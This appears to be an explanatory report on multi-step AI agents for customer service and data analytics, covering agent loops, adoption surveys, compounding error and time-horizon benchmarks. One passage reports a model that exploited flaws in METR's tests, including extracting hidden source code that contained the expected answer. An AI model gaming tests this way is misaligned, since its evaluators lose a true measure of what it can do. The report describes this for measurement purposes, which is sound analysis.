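# Conversational and data analytics agents: multi-step autonomous work and enterprise risk

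## How a chatbot or analytics agent carries out a task in steps

Conversational agents and data analytics agents are computer systems that carry out business tasks people request in ordinary language. A conversational agent answers questions, looks up orders, changes bookings and issues refunds for customers or employees. A data analytics agent turns a question about a company's records, such as "which products lost money in March?", into database queries, charts and a written answer. Both run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

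An agent here means a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools. Older business software also answered customers and drew charts, but with an agent, the model decides during the task what to do next, often many times in a row, with no person looking at each decision.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money. Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. One tool might take an order number and return the order's details; another might take an order number and an amount and issue a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and ordinary software executes it.

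The agent then works in a loop. The model reads its instructions (the company's rules, the list of tools and the user's request) and the history of the task so far, then chooses a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, such as an order record, a table of sales figures or an error message, to the history. The model reads the updated history and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, when it hands the task to a person, or when the software reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The model retains nothing between passes, so its only information about the task is the text it receives each time.

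One decision by the agent, together with the action that follows from it, is a step. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from instruction to final result, and the trace is the stored record of everything the agent did in that run. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, write a run as a formula:

A(T, D₀, E, M) → ((a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R)

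Here T is the task in ordinary language, D₀ the initial state of the data, E the environment where the tools run, and M the model. Each step i consists of an action aᵢ, an observation oᵢ (what the tool returned) and the state of the data afterwards, Dᵢ. R is the finished product, such as a report. The formula describes data agents, but it also fits an agent handling a refund if D includes the order record and the customer's balance.

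The observation oᵢ gives only a partial view of Dᵢ. A query may return a total for the quarter with no sign that the underlying table is missing the last two days of sales. The agent chooses its next action based on that total alone.

### Model and harness

The harness is the software that runs the loop. It sends text to the model, executes the tool calls, stores the state of the task and handles failures such as a database that does not respond. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 research papers, also separates the part that decides on an action from the software that turns a single answer into a long series of actions. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, but it treats measuring how much each part contributes as an open problem.

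Most companies build their own harness but use a model that another company owns. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 teams used a closed model from an outside developer, and 17 had written their own harness. Some teams kept an old model running alongside its successor because they had fitted their prompts and tests to the old one, and the newer model broke the agent.

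An experiment at the e-commerce company Rakuten suggests how much the harness contributes. In *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues (2026) split the work of answering business questions among five specialised agents and compared this with one agent that did everything from a single prompt. With GPT-4.1 in both, the five-agent system passed 95.3% of 300 tests and the single agent passed 72.7%. The five-agent system still passed 79.7% with Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker open model, and they concluded that the design contributed more than the choice of model.

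The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the single agent ran without the filter that screens incoming questions in the larger system. Forty of the 300 tests were attacks and other forbidden requests, and the single agent failed 19 of them. It passed 75.8% of the other 260 tests, which were analytical questions. If the Llama version of the larger system blocked all 40 forbidden requests, it passed 76.5% of the analytical questions, almost the same as the single agent. The GPT-4.1 version keeps a clear advantage on these questions, with 94.6% passed.

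### Two tasks, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle they bought last week leaks and to ask for a refund. A customer-service agent might handle the request as follows.

1. **Identify the customer.** The agent asks for an email address or order number and calls a tool that matches it to an account.
2. **Read the order.** A second tool returns the items, prices, delivery date and any earlier refunds.
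3. **Apply the policy.** The agent retrieves the refund rules, compares them with the order and decides on a full refund, a partial one, a refusal, or a transfer to a human colleague.
4. **Pay.** It calls the payment tool with the order number and the amount.
5. **Update the record.** It marks the order as refunded, so that the accounts and the next person to open the file show the same thing.
6. **Reply.** It tells the customer what it has done and when the money will arrive.

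The second case starts with a manager who asks an analytics agent: "Why did revenue fall last quarter?"

1. **Interpret the question.** The agent settles which revenue (orders placed or invoices paid, before or after returns), which quarter (calendar or financial) and which earlier period to compare it with.
2. **Choose tables.** A large company may have several tables with a revenue column, and the agent picks the ones that fit its reading of the question.
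3. **Write queries.** It writes them in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs them, and rewrites any that fail.
4. **Compare segments.** It breaks the fall down by region, product and type of customer to find where the loss is concentrated.
5. **Explain.** It names a cause, for example that two wholesale customers stopped ordering.
6. **Recommend.** It proposes something to do about it, such as a new offer to those two customers.

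Each item in these lists is at least one step in the strict sense. Writing queries and comparing segments can take dozens of steps, because each result may require another query. In both lists, later items depend on earlier ones. A refund is wrong if the chatbot applies the right policy to the wrong order, and a careful comparison of segments is wrong if the analytics agent takes them from the wrong table.

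The tasks differ in how many of their steps are known beforehand. Nearly every refund goes through the same six steps, and the shop can check the outcome against written rules. The revenue question has no such fixed sequence. Zhou and colleagues point out that a data science task rarely has one canonical solution, and that the best next action often depends on what the previous tool returns. The tasks also have different effects. If the agent has permission, the refund moves money and changes a record, whereas the analytics agent leaves the database unchanged and influences the company through what the manager decides after reading the answer.

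### Who chooses the next step

Companies automated both tasks long before language models. In a scripted chatbot, a developer writes a tree of questions and answers in advance, and the customer's click or keyword selects a branch. Such a bot can handle "I want a refund" well, but it cannot help a customer who paid half by gift card, threw away the box and would accept a replacement if it came by Friday, unless the developer foresaw that combination.

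Fixed workflow automation is similar but has no conversation. The developer specifies a graph of tasks and the conditions for passing from one to the next. For example, the workflow might pay if the order is less than 30 days old and costs less than 50 euros. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data jobs. Airflow executes the graph that developers wrote, whereas a data agent selects and revises its actions as the data change. An advantage of the fixed graph is that it treats the same case the same way every time.

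With a business dashboard, an analyst defines the charts beforehand, and the manager reading them chooses each step. A manager who sees that revenue fell might click on a region, notice something odd and click again, carrying out by hand the loop that an agent would run. Dashboards remain very common in large companies. Latvia's national statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, reports in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) that 78.2% of the country's large firms use business-intelligence software, the category that includes dashboards, and 62.9% use some form of AI. Across firms of all sizes, AI is more common than business-intelligence software, at 18.5% compared with 15.8%.

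In an agent, the model chooses the next step after each result, while the task is running. A chatbot that uses a language model to phrase its replies is still a scripted bot if the developer's decision tree determines what happens next, so fluent conversation doesn't show that a chatbot is an agent.

Many real systems fall between the two. The developers of Rakuten's platform set a fixed order for its five agents: one retrieves data, one analyses it, one writes the report, one suggests follow-up questions and one prepares the chart settings. Within the first stage, though, the model picks the tables and writes the SQL, with read-only access to the data. This system would handle the revenue question, but the published sequence doesn't return from analysis to retrieval, so if comparing the segments raised a new question, the manager would have to ask it.

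This mixed form is the most common among the systems that Pan and colleagues examined. Sixteen of their 20 case studies followed a structured workflow, with the order of steps set by the developers. One system, which prepares requests for insurance approval of medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change which steps are included. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore without a structured workflow, and it did so in an isolated test environment with automatic checks on the results.

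### Task length, reading capacity and memory

Descriptions of agents often run together three properties that Chen and colleagues separate. The first is a property of the task, the number of decisions, each building on earlier ones, needed to get from the request to the result. The refund needs perhaps six to ten decisions, and the revenue question perhaps thirty. "Task length" can also mean the time a skilled person would need, perhaps five minutes for the refund and an afternoon for the revenue analysis. The two measures need not agree, so a claim that agents can handle "longer tasks", or that they fail more often on them, is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

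The second property is the amount of text the model can read in one pass. Developers call this the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The third is whether the system as a whole can still use information from one step or conversation in a later one. The harness may keep that information in the text the model reads, or store it in a database and look it up when needed.

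An agent can have any one of the three without the others. It can work through a long task with a small context window if the harness keeps summarising earlier steps, though a summary may drop something important. A model with a large context window has no memory of last week's customer if every conversation starts with an empty context, so a company whose service agent forgets returning customers will not solve the problem by paying for a larger window. A shopping assistant that remembers shoe sizes for years may never carry out a task of more than two steps.

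Chen and colleagues also distinguish a session, a continuous period of interaction, from an attempt at a task (a run). A customer who asks for a refund and then for a change of address has started two runs in one session. If the refund has to wait until the returned kettle reaches the warehouse, that run spans two sessions, and the agent needs a stored record of the first session to finish it.

### What companies deploy in late 2026

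Official statistics count users of AI in general far more often than users of agents, and even the general figure depends heavily on who answers and what the question is. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the share of all firms using AI, and the software developer Willison (2026) plots it by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Canada's figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), and Britain's from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Two surveys of firms or their senior executives found much higher shares. One is the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), and the other is *Firm Data on AI* (2026), for which Yotzov, Barrero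 and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

| Source | Firms covered | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada | Canada, in producing goods or delivering services | April–May 2026 | 19.2% |
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US, any business function | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Willison, from Census data | US, 250 or more employees (average of six surveys) | to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
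| ONS | UK, 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| New York Fed | Service firms in New York and northern New Jersey | August 2026 | 61% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US, UK, Germany and Australia | published February 2026 | 69% |

ONS attributes part of the spread in estimates to point of view. Low estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or use in particular functions, while high ones tend to capture a manager's broad view of whether the firm uses any AI. Wording also has a large effect. In September 2025, about 12% of the largest American firms reported using AI in "producing goods or services". In November the Bureau began to ask about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the share was around 30%. These numbers don't show how much of the rise was real. The series may break again, because since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", following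 an executive order. The question's examples include virtual agents for customer service and data analysis.

Firms that use AI mostly make limited use of it. Only 10% of British firms that use AI and have ten or more employees describe their use as extensive. Among firms using AI in the New York Fed's region, 17% of workers use it at the median service firm and 7% at the median manufacturer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 57% of firms with AI use it in three business functions or fewer.

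Statistics Canada has the closest data to the two running cases. Among Canadian businesses that use AI, 36.6% use it for data analytics and 28.2% for virtual agents or chatbots. Since 19.2% of businesses use AI, these are about 7% and 5% of all businesses. Chatbots are more common than analytics among businesses with 100 or more employees, where about 14% have an AI chatbot or virtual agent and 11% use AI for data analytics. These categories do not separate agents that can pay a refund from bots that only answer questions, so the share of businesses with actual agents must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

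Few figures cover agents specifically. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in the spring of 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% used AI and 7% of those used "agentic AI", or about one business in a hundred. Reported use was much higher in finance in 2026. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed regulated firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year.

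The gap between 1% and 80% partly reflects eighteen months of rapid change, but the samples also have little in common. Only about 100 financial firms completed the second survey. All were regulated and reported on themselves, and a firm with one agent in one department counted the same as a firm with hundreds. The 2% figure is more informative about unsupervised work. Financial firms also seem to start with internal uses of AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common uses at pilot stage or beyond were internal ones such as process automation (79%) and data visualisation (75%).

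The people who build these agents decide how far they go on their own. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% carried out fewer than five. Employees made up 52% of the users and outside customers 40%. Several teams deliberately started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and an expert was close by. When the users were customers, teams tended to set the order of actions in advance, restrict which documents the agent could consult and require human approval at critical points.

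A refund agent under those rules would complete the first three items on its list and then wait for someone to approve the payment. The data are from 2025 and come from volunteers whom the researchers reached largely through their own networks. Models can now carry out much longer tasks, so the limits in use today may well be looser, but no official survey yet counts the steps agents take.

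## How errors compound across steps

A small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure over a whole run. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete about 92% of refunds without a mistake if each takes eight steps, and about 74% of revenue questions if each takes thirty. A one-line formula describes this compounding error. Real agents depart from the formula in several ways, some of which make long runs safer than it predicts and others more dangerous.

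### The basic formula

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. In a run of two steps, the agent must get the first right (probability p) and then the next (p again), so it succeeds with probability p × p. Each further step multiplies the result by p once more, and for n steps:

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the longest task that the agent can complete with a chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

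n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, a 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time, and the chance of success falls to 50% at about 69 steps. The table gives the approximate longest task for other accuracies and required success rates.

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 0.01% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
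| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Once step accuracy is high, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) see this as grounds for optimism, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on single-question tests but has a large effect on long tasks. By their formula, an agent with a step accuracy of 50% can double the task length it completes half the time by reaching 71%, then double it again at 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

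By the same arithmetic, companies that need few failures must limit agents to much shorter tasks. Whatever the step accuracy, the task length at 50% success is 69 times the length at 99%. An agent with a step accuracy of 99.9% has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, but a company that accepts only one failed run in a hundred has to limit it to 10. The refund fits within 10 steps, but the revenue question takes more.

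If an agent is 95% accurate per step, multiplying across 20 steps gives it a 36% chance of finishing the task. Many web pages say agents are this accurate, but they give no data for the 95%. A single figure would mean little anyway, because steps range from copying an order number to deciding which definition of revenue the manager meant.

Errors also compound when one wrong result makes later ones wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds an intermediate table early in an analysis and forgets to filter out deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table, so every later figure is too high. The missing filter is a root error, an initial mistake that makes later results wrong. Under Sinha and colleagues' definition of step accuracy, a step is correct if the agent handles it properly given its inputs. An agent could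 therefore get 29 of 30 steps right and still deliver a report in which every number is wrong.

### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on four premises:

1. Every step is necessary, so one failed step ruins the run.
2. Step accuracy is constant.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.
4. Nobody corrects anything, neither the agent nor the software around it nor a person.

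A run that the formula counts as failed can still succeed if its errors are corrected, as the next section discusses. The formula's other assumptions are also false to some degree, and some lead it to overestimate the failure rate while others lead it to underestimate it.

The assumption that every step is necessary fits the refund better than the revenue question. An analytics agent may run a dozen exploratory queries that add nothing to its final explanation, and a mistake in one of them often does no harm. For this reason, Wang and colleagues measure a task by the smallest number of effective actions needed to complete it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 takes eight actions. An agent that takes 50 because it keeps failing at the same small thing is still doing an eight-action task, so using n = 50 in the formula would be a mistake.

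Errors normally don't compound across separate tasks. If a shop processes 1,000 refunds of eight steps each, an error in one refund normally leaves the other 999 intact, so the shop doesn't need 8,000 correct steps in a row.

### Accuracy during a run

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave each language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The prompt contained the procedure and all the facts, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge, and any failure was in carrying out the instructions.

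They first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

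Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Inherited errors cannot explain this, because the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the presence of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

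Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors after seeing its own. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but still got worse when the history contained mistakes. A plausible reason is that training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

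Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, were largely unaffected. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because their training rewards correct results more than probable continuations of the text. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approach each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

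Reasoning also allowed far longer chains. When asked for many additions in a single turn, the large models without reasoning could not manage more than six. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the basic formula held, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 9,750 steps. This estimate probably overstates step accuracy, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them in any order, which it cannot do with a chain of real decisions.

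These were the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones can do more. The experiment is also much simpler than office work. Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because a real agent has many possible actions at each step and often several good plans. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated online shopping. Self-conditioning is probably less of a risk for a company that builds its chatbot on a reasoning model than for one that chooses a model without reasoning because it is faster or cheaper.

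### Errors that cluster

Self-conditioning also breaks the assumption that errors are independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Errors can also cluster because they share a cause. For example, an analytics agent that misunderstands which column holds the currency will repeat the mistake in every query that uses that column. They can cluster within a task, too, if it is harder than others at every step.

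For a given average step accuracy, clustering of errors makes error-free runs more common. Suppose half of a company's questions concern tidy, well-documented tables and half concern messy ones. The agent never errs on the tidy tables, and its step accuracy on the messy ones is 98%. The average is 99%, so the formula predicts that 37% of 100-step runs will succeed. But all the runs on tidy tables succeed and 13% of those on messy tables do, which makes the overall success rate 57%. The formula therefore underestimates the company's overall success rate and greatly overestimates the rate on messy tables.

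In this example, one run in 100 goes wrong at the first step. Among the runs still free of errors after 100 steps, only 12% involve messy tables, so about one in 430 goes wrong at the next step. Someone who looked only at the overall failure rates would conclude that the agent becomes more careful over time, although its accuracy on each kind of table never changes.

### From steps to hours

Steps are hard to compare across different kinds of work, so much of the evidence measures a task's length by the time a person would need. The main source is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks, for which it has measured or estimated how long skilled people take. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to human time. The human time at which the curve crosses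 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon". This is a measure of task difficulty rather than of how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2025) used METR's data to propose an equivalent of pⁿ for time. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its half-life would be the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and an equal amount of work on Tuesday. One advantage of this model is that it doesn't require defining a step, since a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a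 row.

If the failure rate is constant, the length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it can complete 50% of the time. The 90% length should be about a seventh of the 50% length, and the 99% length about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% length of 59 minutes, so its 80% length should have been 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which is close given the noise.

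Human results did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also noted that a mix of stronger and weaker people, or of easier and harder tasks, would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate on each task.

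In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use to describe failures and deaths. If T is the 50% length and t the length of the task:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The value of k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's original rule. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises, as with a machine that wears out. Hamilton found values below 1 for every language model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that this probably refuted his earlier hypothesis. He estimates k at about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people. Newer models have a longer T, but k has hardly changed.

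The next table shows what the formula predicts for an agent with a 50% length of 10 hours.

| Shape k | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 99.3% | 93% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 97.3% | 87% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 95.7% | 84% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.37 (people) | 88% | 74% | 50% | 41% |

A lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% length and lowers it on shorter ones. The short tasks matter more to companies, which usually give agents many of them before trusting agents with long tasks. Most of their runs therefore lie in the range where the constant rate is too optimistic. With k at 0.7, the agent fails 13% of one-hour tasks, compared with 7% under a constant rate. On six-minute tasks, about as long as the refund task, failures rise from 0.7% to 2.7%, so a firm with 10,000 such tasks a month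 would have about 270 failures where it expected 70. At 20 hours the constant rate is too pessimistic, with three failures in four runs instead of two in three, but few companies would leave an agent unsupervised at either rate.

These numbers illustrate the shape of the curve. METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the task length at which the same agent succeeds half the time might be quite different for refunds.

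The Weibull curve may also be the wrong choice. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, and Hamilton found that it fitted slightly better. The two nearly coincide at middling success rates, but at the 99% level the Weibull gives a task length one-twentieth as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain". METR later tested eleven alternative curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A version of the log-logistic did best, and the Weibull was not far behind. Settling the question would take a great many very short tasks, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails only a few times in a few hundred tasks, which is too few to estimate its failure rate reliably. METR doesn't publish 99% lengths for this reason, and the companies that most need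 them will have to measure them on their own tasks.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. An agent's progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than its progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Many customer-service requests probably fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, where human time is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

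Hamilton's falling failure rate and the increase in errors that Sinha and colleagues saw during a run can both be true, because they concern different things. Sinha and colleagues tracked the same kind of step from the first turn to the hundredth. Hamilton compared success on tasks of different lengths, and METR doesn't record when each run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the falling rate on its own, as with the tidy and messy tables. METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% length is a little over two hours, support this reading. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

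### How long a task agents can now finish

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

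The lengths at 80% success are far shorter. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has a 50% length of 12 hours but an 80% length of just over one hour. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% length would be almost four hours. Part of the gap comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve. When METR recalculated as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% length nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% length fell to nine. A model that does strictly better can therefore have a shorter 50% length, because one curve is fitted to all the tasks.

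Such figures are highly uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. Removing the public tasks, which are a minority, lowers the model's 50% length from 12 hours to about 7. The test had too few long tasks for models this capable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. METR later considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

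Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated length depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

METR's trend in the length of tasks agents can complete is more certain than the individual lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The individual lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A company can rely on METR's data to show that agents are improving very fast, but not to decide whether a given agent can handle a six-hour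 task.

The benchmark tasks also come with complete instructions and a result that a program can check, and METR compares the agent with a capable newcomer, not with an employee who already knows the firm's systems. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents finish 46% of the research tasks its staff delegate to them, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Taken at face value, this means the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours on real delegated work, compared with about a week on the benchmark.

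*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison of task lengths at 80% success. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap depends on how Naam converted benchmark scores into hours and on which tasks employees chose to delegate. Employees may delegate tedious tasks, or ones they are stuck on. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that people disagree about what the gap means.

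Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work, even within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average of the two rates would be misleading for both kinds of work. Success rates for the refund and the revenue question probably differ at least as much.

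### Runs that go well and runs that derail

When experiments make the same tasks longer, success changes more abruptly than the smooth curves so far suggest. Wang and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark from more than 700 tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as extra filters on a database query, or by combining several tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

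Under the basic formula, each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the success rate falls fastest at the start. In HORIZON, success instead held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. On websites the drop came after very few added subtasks, whereas agents that worked with databases and operating systems maintained moderate performance for longer. After the drop, the stronger and weaker models performed almost equally badly in all three settings. A company that has found a safe task length for one kind of work therefore can't assume the same length is safe for another, and paying for a better model may make little difference when a task is far too long.

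The sharp drop doesn't fit the Weibull curve with its falling failure rate either. This is probably because METR compares separate tasks of different lengths, while HORIZON keeps adding to the same tasks, which gives the agent more to plan and more instructions to remember. Wang and colleagues found that planning errors and forgotten instructions became more common as tasks grew. In one of their database examples, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on them, even though the instruction is still in the text the model reads.

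HORIZON tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four settings. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, which would presumably break down later in a task. Another language model assigned the causes of failure, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 failed runs. The agreement was strong, but that is a small sample for conclusions about four kinds of work.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a "useful null model", a baseline to compare results with rather than a law that experiments have confirmed. In the evidence they review, long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, rather than get gradually worse.

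The survey's main example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs where it fell into what the survey calls a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear connection with the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them. The survey also cites a study in which programming agents often found the right piece of code and then failed. If errors had compounded independently at each step, the failures would have been spread over the whole run.

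Self-conditioning could produce such a split, because each mistake makes the next more likely and a run without mistakes tends to stay that way. But it cannot fully explain the split in current agents if reasoning models are largely immune to it. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict what sets off a derailment. There may sometimes be a warning, though, since in one study they describe, the traces of programming agents showed measurable signs of trouble before the runs failed.

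## Whether errors are caught before the run ends

The formula pⁿ assumes that every mistake is final, but agents often recover. For example, when a query fails and the database returns an error message, the agent rewrites the query. Recovery takes two separate abilities, noticing that something is wrong and fixing it. An agent may notice that regional sales don't add up to the company total but have no idea which region is wrong. It may also miss a wrong currency that it could easily correct, because nothing signals the error.

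Let e be the chance of an error at a step, d the chance that a check notices an error, and r the chance that the agent repairs an error once the check has noticed it. The error rate that remains is:

e × (1 − d × r)

Suppose an agent errs on 2% of steps and a task has 50 steps. Without correction, it succeeds 36% of the time. Now suppose a check catches 90% of errors and the agent repairs 89% of those, so that about 80% of all errors are repaired. Uncorrected errors then fall to 0.4% of steps, and the success rate rises to 82%.

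Now suppose that the check cannot detect half of the errors but still removes 80% of the others. The remaining error rate is 1.2% and success is only 55%. Perfecting the check would raise success to just 61%, because the errors it cannot detect would all remain. Adding a different kind of check that removed 80% of those errors would bring success back to 82%.

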